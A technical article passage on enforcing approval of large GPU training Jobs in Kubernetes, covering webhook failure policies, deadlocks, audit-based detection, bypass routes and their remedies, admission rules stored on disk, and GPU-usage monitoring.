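The API server evaluates a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy itself, so evaluation doesn't depend on a connection to a policy service. If the API server is down, it can't accept Jobs either. But evaluation can still fail if an expression produces an error.

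The approval policy checks that a Job has the optional `completions` field before comparing it with `parallelism`. Without that check, the expression would try to read a missing field if the researcher left `completions` out of her file. With `Fail`, the API server would refuse her Job, and she would probably report the bug. With `Ignore`, it would accept her 512-GPU Job without approval. This would happen every time she submitted the file, not only during an outage.

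Setting `failurePolicy` to `Fail` blocks the Job only if the binding's actions include `Deny`, because those actions also apply to errors. With `[Warn, Audit]`, the API server still accepts the Job.

A webhook's match conditions can produce errors too. If any condition is false, the API server skips the webhook, even if another condition has an error. If none is false but at least one has an error, the API server applies the failure policy without calling the webhook.

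Policies that the API server loads from files have stricter safeguards. According to Kubernetes, the API server doesn't start if one of these files is invalid. If a later edit makes a file invalid, the API server logs an error and keeps using the last valid version.

Kyverno can combine both approaches by generating a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy from one of its own policies. Kyverno's *ValidatingPolicy* describes this as faster and more resilient. It works well for counting the GPUs in a Job, but a rule that uses Kyverno's extra functions to fetch an approval record still needs the webhook.

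### What 43 minutes of downtime costs

Suppose the policy service is available 99.9% of the time. In 30 days, which have 43,200 minutes, it is down for 43.2 minutes.

If the webhook fails open, one request during those 43.2 minutes can start an unapproved run that lasts for weeks. This is unlikely to happen by accident. If researchers submit 20 large jobs a month at random times, an average of 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 jobs a month fall in the downtime, or about one every four years.

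A submitter who keeps trying is much more likely to get through. A script that submits the unapproved Job once a minute makes 43,200 attempts in 30 days, and about 43 of them fall in the downtime. The submitter faces no penalty for a refusal. A launch tool that retries every failed submission would also get through eventually, even with no malicious intent.

If the webhook fails closed, nobody can start a large job during those 43.2 minutes. If the policy service also checks GPU pods, an approved run can't replace a failed pod during that time either. The researcher's template has `restartPolicy: Never`, so every failed pod needs a replacement, and her training program probably can't continue with 63 pods.

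Published failure rates indicate roughly how often this would happen. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 machines (504 GPUs), almost the same size as the researcher's run. That is 0.31 failures a day for 64 machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a lower rate for a job of about 32,000 GPUs: 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 machines per day, or 0.15 a day for 64 machines.

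*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) uses a mean of 20,000 hours between failures for a tray of 2 GPUs at Meta. At that rate, the researcher's run on 256 trays would have 0.31 failures a day, the same as in the 504-GPU cluster. New hardware can be much less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day in a system of more than 1,600 newly deployed accelerators, which scales to at most 1.8 a day for 512.

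If failures are independent of the policy service's downtime, 0.1% of them coincide with it:

| Source of the failure rate | Failures per day on 512 GPUs | One failure falls in the downtime about every |
|---|---|---|
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | 0.15 | 19 years |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 0.31 | 9 years |
| Quirk and colleagues | 0.31 | 9 years |
| *SIGMA* | 1.8 | year and a half |

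If the downtime is a single outage, a pod that fails during it waits 21.6 minutes on average for the service to return. With all 512 GPUs idle, that wastes 184 GPU-hours. Such a failure happens once every nine years on average, so the average loss is less than 2 GPU-hours a month, out of the 368,640 that the run uses. A cluster with 20 runs of this size would lose about 35 GPU-hours a month.

The delay is also modest compared with an ordinary recovery. Quirk and colleagues assume that detecting a fault takes one minute, restarting the job takes six, and the average repair takes 24 hours. A run without a spare machine would usually still be waiting for the repair long after the policy service had recovered.

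These estimates are least reliable for long outages. If the policy service stayed down for a 64-hour weekend, a run with 0.31 failures a day would have a better than even chance of losing a pod, and all 512 GPUs could then stand idle until Monday. A training machine and the policy service may also fail together more often than the table indicates, because one power fault can take down both. Inference services may need extra pods within minutes when traffic rises, so even a short outage could affect customers.

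### Which way an approval rule should fail

iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, another lesson in its Kubernetes course, recommends that most policy checks fail open. Its reasoning is that missing a check during a rare outage does less harm than freezing every change in the cluster. Gatekeeper's developers give a more modest reason for their default: they can't know how a particular cluster operates and how that affects the webhook's uptime.

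Admitting pods when the rule cannot be evaluated is sensible if the rule only requires every pod to have a team label. If a pod without the label gets in during an outage, somebody can add it the next day. But nobody can recover the GPU time that an unapproved run has used, and the user may already have copied the model elsewhere. The people an approval rule is meant to stop can choose when to submit their jobs, so they may take advantage of a rare outage that other users would miss.

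Kubernetes recommends failing open for mutating webhooks, but only if a validating rule checks the final object. For example, if a webhook that adds default memory limits is down, a later rule can still reject pods without limits. The approval rule is the final check, so if it fails open, no later rule can reject the researcher's Job.

Portal's *Fail-closed semantics*, from a small open-source project with its own admission webhook, adds that failing closed makes a broken webhook obvious. Users complain within minutes when they can't deploy anything, whereas operators might not notice for months that a webhook is failing open. This argument is weaker for a rule that covers only large jobs, because a cluster may go a week without a large job. The operator would need an automatic test or an alert to notice the problem sooner.

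Administrators may also disable a fail-closed rule if it blocks too much. When nobody can deploy anything, the quickest fix is to switch the webhook to `Ignore` or delete it. The approval gate then stays open until someone remembers to restore it, which could take much longer than the original outage.

An approval rule should fail closed, but it should apply to so few requests that nobody is tempted to remove it during an outage. Kueue already fails closed when an AdmissionCheck is missing, though this stops the whole queue. Big Bang, the US Defense Department's platform, also sets its Kyverno policies to `Fail` in its *kyverno-policies values.yaml*.

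### When the rule blocks its own recovery

A policy service usually runs in the cluster it protects, so it and the API server depend on each other. Gatekeeper's documentation gives an extreme example in which an administrator configures Gatekeeper to fail closed for all requests and then deletes every machine from the cluster. Gatekeeper's pods stop. The cluster needs a new machine to recover, but the API server can't register one without calling Gatekeeper, and Gatekeeper can't run without a machine.

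Kyverno's documentation describes a more likely version, which requires three conditions:

- At least one Kyverno rule on pods fails closed.
- The webhook doesn't exempt Kyverno's own namespace.
- All of Kyverno's pods stop, for instance because an autoscaler removes too many machines at once.

If Kyverno is down and its own namespace isn't exempt from its rules, the API server refuses every replacement Kyverno pod because it can't reach Kyverno to check them. Kyverno now exempts that namespace by default, so its pods can normally restart.

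If a deadlock occurs, an administrator can delete the webhook's configuration, since no webhook can block that change. If the cluster has a program that automatically restores missing configuration, the administrator has to stop that program first, or it may recreate the webhook before the policy service has restarted.

Jetstack, a Kubernetes consultancy, had a related failure in a development cluster on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a managed service. According to Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, it began with a routine upgrade of the cluster's control plane, the machines that run the API server. Jetstack had warned its customer's teams about the upgrade but expected no downtime, and had completed the same upgrade in another environment earlier that day.

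This time, the upgrade didn't finish within the 20 minutes that Jetstack's deployment tool allowed. The API server began to time out intermittently, and teams couldn't deploy their applications. Then GKE started destroying and recreating all the cluster's machines in an endless loop, which interrupted every team's applications.

With help from Google support, Jetstack traced the problem to a validating webhook for Open Policy Agent. As the second control-plane machine started, its API server tried to update a ConfigMap in `kube-system`. The webhook covered this update, but Open Policy Agent wasn't responding, so the update timed out. The new API server couldn't pass its health check without the update, and it crashed and restarted repeatedly.

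The damage spread because machines in the cluster report their health through the API server, which was only intermittently available, so many reports didn't arrive. GKE's automatic repair treats a machine as unhealthy if it reports nothing for about ten minutes, so it replaced healthy machines. The iximiuz Labs lesson gives the opposite order of events, in which automatic repair stopped the webhook's pods and caused the outage.

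Jetstack restored the cluster by deleting the webhook. The webhook's policy checked only Ingresses and Services, two kinds of object that direct network traffic, so it did not need to cover ConfigMaps. Jetstack limited the new webhook to those two types and to the namespaces that developers used. It also added a health check that restarts Open Policy Agent when it stops responding.

Google Cloud's documentation now also warns that a badly configured webhook can stop GKE from changing resources in `kube-system`. GKE monitors clusters for this problem and recommends fixes. Kubernetes made its version 1.37 change to authentication requests because a webhook that covered them could similarly lock a cluster out of its own login system.

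### A narrow rule that fails closed

Jetstack's outage began with a ConfigMap, which an approval rule for GPU jobs has no need to check. An administrator can keep Gatekeeper's general webhook on `Ignore` and add a second entry that calls the same service only for large GPU Jobs:

```yaml
- name: gpu-approval.example.com
  failurePolicy: Fail
  timeoutSeconds: 10
  sideEffects: None
  admissionReviewVersions: ["v1"]
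  clientConfig:
    service:
      namespace: gatekeeper-system
      name: gatekeeper-webhook-service
      path: /v1/admit
    caBundle: <CA_BUNDLE>
  rules:
  - apiGroups: ["batch"]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
    resources: ["jobs"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: sixteen-pods-or-more
    expression: "object.spec.parallelism >= 16"
  - name: gpus-or-claims
    expression: >-
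      object.spec.template.spec.?resourceClaims.hasValue() ||
      (object.spec.template.spec.containers +
      object.spec.template.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])).exists(c,
      c.?resources.?limits[?'nvidia.com/gpu'].hasValue())
  - name: new-or-running
    expression: >-
      request.operation == 'CREATE' ||
      !object.spec.?suspend.orValue(false)
```

The API server evaluates the match conditions itself, so a Job that doesn't meet them can start even if Gatekeeper is down. On machines with 8 GPUs, a Job needs at least 16 pods to reach 128 GPUs, so the first condition skips Jobs with fewer than 16 pods. The second skips Jobs without GPUs or device claims. If the researcher submits her 512-GPU Job during an outage, the general webhook lets it through, but the Job is still blocked because this webhook rejects it and one rejection is enough.

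The third condition skips the webhook for updates that leave a Job suspended, so an operator can suspend a dangerous run while Gatekeeper is down. Without it, the suspension would be blocked, because suspending a Job is an update. Skipping these updates is safe because a suspended Job has no pods, and the webhook checks the Job again when someone resumes it.

The rule on GPU pods can remain a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy because it checks only that the Job controller created the pod, which the API server can establish without Gatekeeper. An approved run can then replace its failed pods during a Gatekeeper outage, and failing closed only delays new and resumed large jobs. If an administrator makes the pod rule look up each Job's approval record, approved runs can no longer replace failed pods during an outage.

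Running more copies of the policy service makes outages rarer. If each of three pods is independently available 99% of the time, all three are down together 0.0001% of the time, or about 2.6 seconds in 30 days. In practice, pods often fail together for a shared reason. Gatekeeper's documentation mentions pods that share a machine, rack, power supply or network switch, and virtual machines on the same physical host. An expired certificate or a bad policy update can also stop all three.

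By default, the scheduler tries to place Gatekeeper's three pods on different machines, but all three may end up on one if the cluster is nearly full. The administrator can require separate machines and also spread the pods across racks or data-centre zones. Another default setting keeps at least one pod running during planned maintenance, though it can't prevent crashes. Kyverno runs one pod for webhook calls by default and recommends three for high availability, so administrators should increase the number before using it for a fail-closed approval rule.

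### Finding jobs that got through

Even with a narrow fail-closed rule, an operator should look for jobs that started without a check. Gatekeeper's general webhook may still be set to `Ignore`, or someone may have changed the approval webhook during an outage.

The API server counts requests that pass because a webhook call failed. Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count metric* describes this counter, which is still an alpha feature and identifies the webhook by name and type. Any increase for the approval webhook should alert an administrator, because the count should stay at zero when the webhook's failure policy is `Fail`.

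The counter doesn't identify the Job or who submitted it. The API server also adds an annotation beginning with `failed-open.` to the audit-log entry for such a request. If the log records Job creations, an investigator can search for this annotation to find the researcher's request and her username.

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy leaves less evidence when it fails open. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the audit annotation for policy failures is recorded when an expression evaluates to false, or when it causes an error and the failure policy is `Fail`. An error under `Ignore` doesn't produce that annotation, which is another reason to keep the default of `Fail`.

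Gatekeeper's audit can find the Job itself. By default, it checks existing objects every 60 seconds and lists violations in the Constraint's status. It runs separately from the pods that answer webhook calls, so it may keep working when they are down. It can also find Jobs that started after an administrator deleted the webhook to end a deadlock. The fail-open counter wouldn't rise for those Jobs because the API server was no longer calling the webhook.

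But the audit only reports violations, so the 64 pods in the researcher's unapproved Job would keep running after the audit found it, until somebody acted. A program could watch the audit results and suspend any new large Job listed there. The Job would use only about 8.5 GPU-hours in one minute, so a quick response would prevent almost all the unapproved computing. For runs that are already several days old, the program should alert a person instead, because an approval record missing from Gatekeeper's copies could make an approved run look like a violation.

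By default, Gatekeeper's audit also lists only 20 violations for each Constraint. If 30 old Jobs violate the approval rule, the researcher's new one may not appear, so the administrator should clear old violations or raise the limit. Styra, the company founded by Open Policy Agent's creators, similarly advises customers of its own product who rely on finding violations afterwards. It tells them to put every rule into enforcing mode, so that the list contains only objects the cluster should have refused.

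## GPU workloads and periods that admission control does not cover

Gatekeeper's audit can find an unapproved Job that was admitted during an outage, because the API server has stored it. But if a GPU process starts on a machine without a request to the API server, there is no stored object to audit, and the API server never evaluates the approval rule.

### GPU work outside the API server

GPU work can escape the approval rule in these ways:

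- The kubelet can start a static pod from a file on its own machine.
- Someone with administrative access to a machine can start a container there without Kubernetes.
- Someone who can write to etcd, the database where the API server stores the cluster's objects, can change those objects directly.
- The GPUs may belong to another Kubernetes cluster, or to a different scheduler such as Slurm, which many research clusters use.

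Restricting access to the machines, the database and the hardware is the remedy for GPU workloads that bypass the API server. Exempt namespaces are a separate problem, because the API server does receive their requests and an administrator can end the exemption.

Static pods exist mainly to run Kubernetes itself. According to Kubernetes' *Static Pods*, the setup tool kubeadm uses them for the API server, the scheduler and etcd. GPU machines rarely run these components, so an administrator can usually disable static pods there by leaving the kubelet's `staticPodPath` and `staticPodURL` settings empty. Some teams use static pods to run a program on every machine, but Kubernetes' *Create static Pods* recommends a DaemonSet for that, and a DaemonSet's pods go through admission.

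The kubelet normally tries to create a mirror pod for each static pod. The mirror pod is a copy on the API server that makes the static pod visible but can't be used to control it. In the example cluster, the rule on GPU pods would refuse a mirror pod that requests GPUs, because the request comes from the kubelet and not the Job controller. The static pod would keep running without appearing in the cluster's list of pods. Administrators should set an alert for any GPU pod request from a kubelet's account, because such a request means that a GPU machine is running a static pod.

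Disabling static pods achieves little if many people can log in to the machine as an administrator and change the setting back. Researchers rarely need administrator access, because they can read their programs' logs through Kubernetes. The operator can limit this access to a small infrastructure team and record each session.

Privileged containers can provide the same access indirectly. Kubernetes' *Securing Admission Controllers* warns that a workload with certain privileges can break out of its container and affect other workloads on the machine. The warning is about protecting policy services, but the risk also applies to GPU machines. A privileged container can usually reach every GPU on its machine, even those its pod didn't request, so the GPU count in the approval rule would be wrong. A cluster with an approval rule should also refuse privileged containers from researchers. GPU drivers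 and device plugins often need privileges, so they should run in a namespace where researchers can't create pods.

The operator can let only the API servers and the few administrators who maintain etcd hold its credentials and connect to it over the network. Backups need similar protection, because restoring an altered backup brings the alterations into the cluster.

No setting in one cluster can control GPUs in another, so an organisation needs a list of all its GPUs that shows which scheduler manages each one, and an approval rule in every scheduler on the list. It can also set the GPU quota to zero in cloud accounts that researchers control. The list should also include machines waiting for installation or repair, which the operator can keep off the network that holds training data and model weights until they join a managed cluster.

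### Periods without a rule

A new cluster can also accept requests before the approval rule takes effect. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy or webhook configuration is an API object, so it has no effect until someone has created it and the API server has loaded it. According to the Kubernetes project, this gap can be significant when administrators restore a cluster from a backup or recover from an etcd failure.

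Restoring a backup can also undo a decision to stop a run. Suppose an administrator backs up etcd on Tuesday, while the researcher's approved 512-GPU job is running. On Wednesday an approver withdraws the approval and suspends the Job. On Thursday etcd fails, and the administrator restores Tuesday's copy. The Job is no longer suspended and its approval record is back, so the run can resume from its last checkpoint without anyone submitting a request. The rule on Jobs doesn't apply because the restore wrote to the database directly.

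The administrator can prevent this by keeping the GPU machines disconnected from the restored API server until someone has compared the restored Jobs with a copy of the approval records kept outside the cluster. A dry run of an unapproved 512-GPU Job can then test whether the rule is working again.

A new rule has no effect on jobs that are already running, according to the Kubernetes design document for policies stored in files. If an administrator installs the approval rule in the second week of an unapproved run, its 64 pods keep running, and the rule on GPU pods accepts replacements for any that fail. The administrator then has to find every running Job of 128 GPUs or more and have someone approve or suspend it. Gatekeeper's audit can list these Jobs. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy doesn't examine existing objects, so using one requires a separate script to find them.

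An administrator with enough permissions can also delete the rule, submit a large Job and restore the rule a minute later. Kubernetes doesn't let ordinary policies and webhooks prevent this, because a faulty rule could then block its own removal. The Kubernetes security guidance recommends that only cluster administrators be able to change webhook configurations or the policy service behind them. This means fewer people could remove the approval rule, but administrators still could.

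### Rules in files on the API server's disk

Kubernetes 1.36 introduced a partial solution, which its developers described in May 2026. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains how an administrator can put policies and webhook configurations in files on the API server's disk, in a directory specified by the `staticManifestsDir` setting. The API server isn't ready to serve requests until it has loaded every file, so these rules have no startup gap. They also keep working when etcd is unavailable.

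Nobody can view or change these rules through the Kubernetes API. Unlike ordinary rules, they can apply to admission configuration, so a rule on disk can protect the approval rule from deletion. Kubernetes' example protects any admission object with a particular label. A shorter version for the example cluster could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
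metadata:
  name: protect-gpu-approval.static.k8s.io
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["admissionregistration.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources:
      - validatingadmissionpolicies
      - validatingadmissionpolicybindings
      - validatingwebhookconfigurations
  validations:
  - expression: >-
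      oldObject.metadata.?labels[?'example.com/protected']
      .orValue('') != 'true'
    message: Protected admission rules cannot be changed or deleted.
```

The file also needs a binding, and both names must end in `.static.k8s.io`, a suffix Kubernetes reserves for rules on disk. The expression reads the label from `oldObject`, the stored version, so it also blocks an update that removes the label. An administrator therefore can't remove the label and then delete the rule.

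The approval policy and its binding both need the label, since deleting the binding alone would turn the policy off. If the cluster relies on Kueue's mutating webhook to suspend jobs, the list of resources should also include `mutatingwebhookconfigurations`. With Gatekeeper, an administrator could delete the Constraint without touching the webhook, so the policy would also have to cover Constraints and their templates.

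The protection can also block legitimate changes. Some policy services update their own webhook configuration, for example to install a new certificate. If that configuration has the label, the API server refuses the update unless the policy exempts the service's account.

To change a protected rule, an administrator edits the file on disk. The API server watches the directory and loads changes without a restart. By default, it also checks the directory every minute in case it missed a change. A rule on disk can safely cover admission configuration because the administrator can fix a faulty rule without using the API.

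### Which approval rules can move to disk

Rules on disk have to work before the rest of the cluster is available, so they can't refer to API objects. A policy can't have parameters, and a webhook must use a URL instead of the name of a service in the cluster. These limits determine which of the example cluster's rules an administrator could store in files:

| Rule | What it needs | Can it be a file? |
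|---|---|---|
| Only the Job controller may create GPU pods | the request | yes |
| Large Jobs must have a Kueue admission gate, which only the approval program may remove | the request and the stored Job | yes |
| Large Jobs must match the list of approvals | a parameter object | no |
| Gatekeeper or Kyverno checks the approval record | a policy service | only if the API server can reach the service by URL |

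A CEL policy stored on disk can't use parameters to look up an approval record. With the Kueue gate, the policy doesn't need to look it up, because the approval program reads the record.

An organisation that approves only a few large runs a month could also write the approvals into the policy file. The CEL expression would list the name, submitter, maximum size and image of each approved Job. Approvers could review changes to the file in a code repository, and a deployment tool could copy the new version to the API server. Every approval would depend on that tool, and a researcher could not submit her Job until the API server had loaded the new file.

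The approval service could also run outside the cluster and keep its own records. A webhook configured on disk could call the service by URL, and cluster administrators could not remove that webhook through the API. The security guidance recommends that the API server and the service authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic. It also recommends a dedicated webhook for each cluster over a shared one, because an attack on a shared service would affect every cluster that uses it.

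Each API server reads its own files, and Kubernetes doesn't synchronise them. Suppose a load balancer sends each request at random to one of a cluster's three API servers, and one server is missing the new policy. The researcher's unapproved Job has a one-in-three chance of reaching that server. If she resubmits it after every refusal, it will take three attempts on average to get through. Kubernetes publishes a hash of each server's files as a metric, so the operator can set an alert for differing or missing hashes.

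Storing rules on disk also shifts trust to the people who can change files on the control-plane machines. This helps only if those people aren't also the cluster's administrators, or if someone else reviews their changes. Auditors can't list these rules through the API, so they need access to the files or to the API server's metrics and logs. Customers of a managed cloud service usually can't set up this feature themselves, as with the `limitedResources` setting for quotas.

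The feature was off by default in Kubernetes 1.36. It moved to beta in version 1.37, released in August 2026, and has been on by default since then, according to the Kubernetes list of feature settings. An administrator still has to write the files and set the directory. The design document for the beta keeps the limits on parameters, service names and synchronisation. Before the feature can become stable, the document requires feedback from at least two production users and stable production use over at least two releases. Kubernetes plans to release the next version, 1.38, on 16 December.

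### Comparing busy GPUs with approved jobs

A training job that bypasses the API server still has to use GPUs. Monitoring software such as NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager measures how busy each GPU is, and the kubelet can list which GPUs it has assigned to which pods. An operator can combine the two to look for busy GPUs that don't belong to any job the API server has accepted.

Suppose the example cluster has 128 machines with 8 GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs. The researcher's approved run has 512 of them, and Jobs too small to need approval have another 240, so 752 GPUs are assigned. The monitoring software reports 880 busy GPUs:

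| | Busy | Idle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to accepted Jobs | 712 | 40 | 752 |
| Not assigned | 168 | 104 | 272 |
| Total | 880 | 144 | 1,024 |

The operator should compare individual GPUs by their identifiers, because comparing only the totals undercounts the GPUs doing unexplained work. The totals differ by 880 − 752 = 128, but 40 of the assigned GPUs are idle, perhaps while their programs load data, so the real number is 168, or 21 full machines.

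Some of this activity may be harmless, such as a hardware test after a repair. If the infrastructure team records its tests, the operator can exclude the GPUs under test and investigate any other GPU that stays busy and unassigned for 15 minutes. In that time 168 GPUs use 42 GPU-hours, far less than they would use in a run that lasts weeks.

The comparison should also trace each pod to its Job and approval record. If someone writes a Job directly to etcd, or submits it while the rule is missing, Kubernetes assigns its GPUs as usual. All 512 GPUs would appear in the top row of the table, and only the missing approval record would reveal the problem.

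A person with administrative access to a machine could stop or falsify its monitoring, so the operator should investigate any machine that stops reporting. Power meters outside the machines provide a separate check. A server with 8 current training GPUs can draw around 10 kilowatts under load, so 21 such servers would draw roughly 210 kilowatts. But neither monitoring nor power metering covers GPUs in a cluster or cloud account that the operator doesn't know about.

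### Checking the audit log against a model

If the operator has configured the API server's audit log to record changes to admission rules, the log can show who deleted a rule and restored it a minute later, which GPU monitoring can't. A suspicious sequence like this can be hard to find among many ordinary requests.

*Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (Silaş and Crăciun, 2026) describes a tool that does this for permissions. The paper uses TLA+, a formal language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them, to model a cluster that several teams share. The model specifies, for example, that a team can't access another team's namespace. The tool reads the audit log in batches and replays each event to update its record of the cluster's state. If an event breaks a rule, the tool sends an alert with the event's identifier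 and continues with the next event.

They tested the tool on a cluster of three virtual machines, with five scenarios that each broke a different rule. In one, an administrator mistakenly gave team A access to team B's namespace, and a member of team A then listed the pods there. Kubernetes allowed the request because the permission was valid, but the tool reported it because it broke a rule in the model. The tool detected the violations in all five scenarios. The researchers had built the model to recognise these violations, so the result shows that the tool works from end to end but not how many unexpected problems it would find.

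In Silaş and Crăciun's tests with 1,000 actions, the tool took about 25 milliseconds to check each event with two teams and 70 milliseconds with ten, which is about 14 events a second. A busy cluster may produce far more, but the tool first discards events that don't matter to the model, and large GPU jobs are rare.

The published model covers namespaces and permissions, and the researchers leave resource use to future work. Checking GPU approvals would mean adding Jobs, approval records and admission rules to the model. The model could then require that every Job of 128 GPUs or more had a valid approval, and that the approval rule was in force, when the API server accepted the Job. The audit log would also have to include the contents of Job requests, because the username and object name alone don't show how many GPUs a Job requests.

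The tool needs access to the audit log through a webhook, which some managed Kubernetes services don't offer. It also can't detect anything that the API server didn't record, such as a container started directly on a machine or work in another cluster. For a static pod, the log contains at most the kubelet's request to create a mirror pod.

A Job that someone writes directly to etcd leaves no creation entry in the audit log, so the operator can find it by listing the cluster's Jobs and looking for any without an entry. This works only if the operator keeps the log for longer than the longest run and stores it where the cluster's administrators can't edit it. Jobs from a restored backup may also lack an entry, so somebody has to check those against the approval records by hand.
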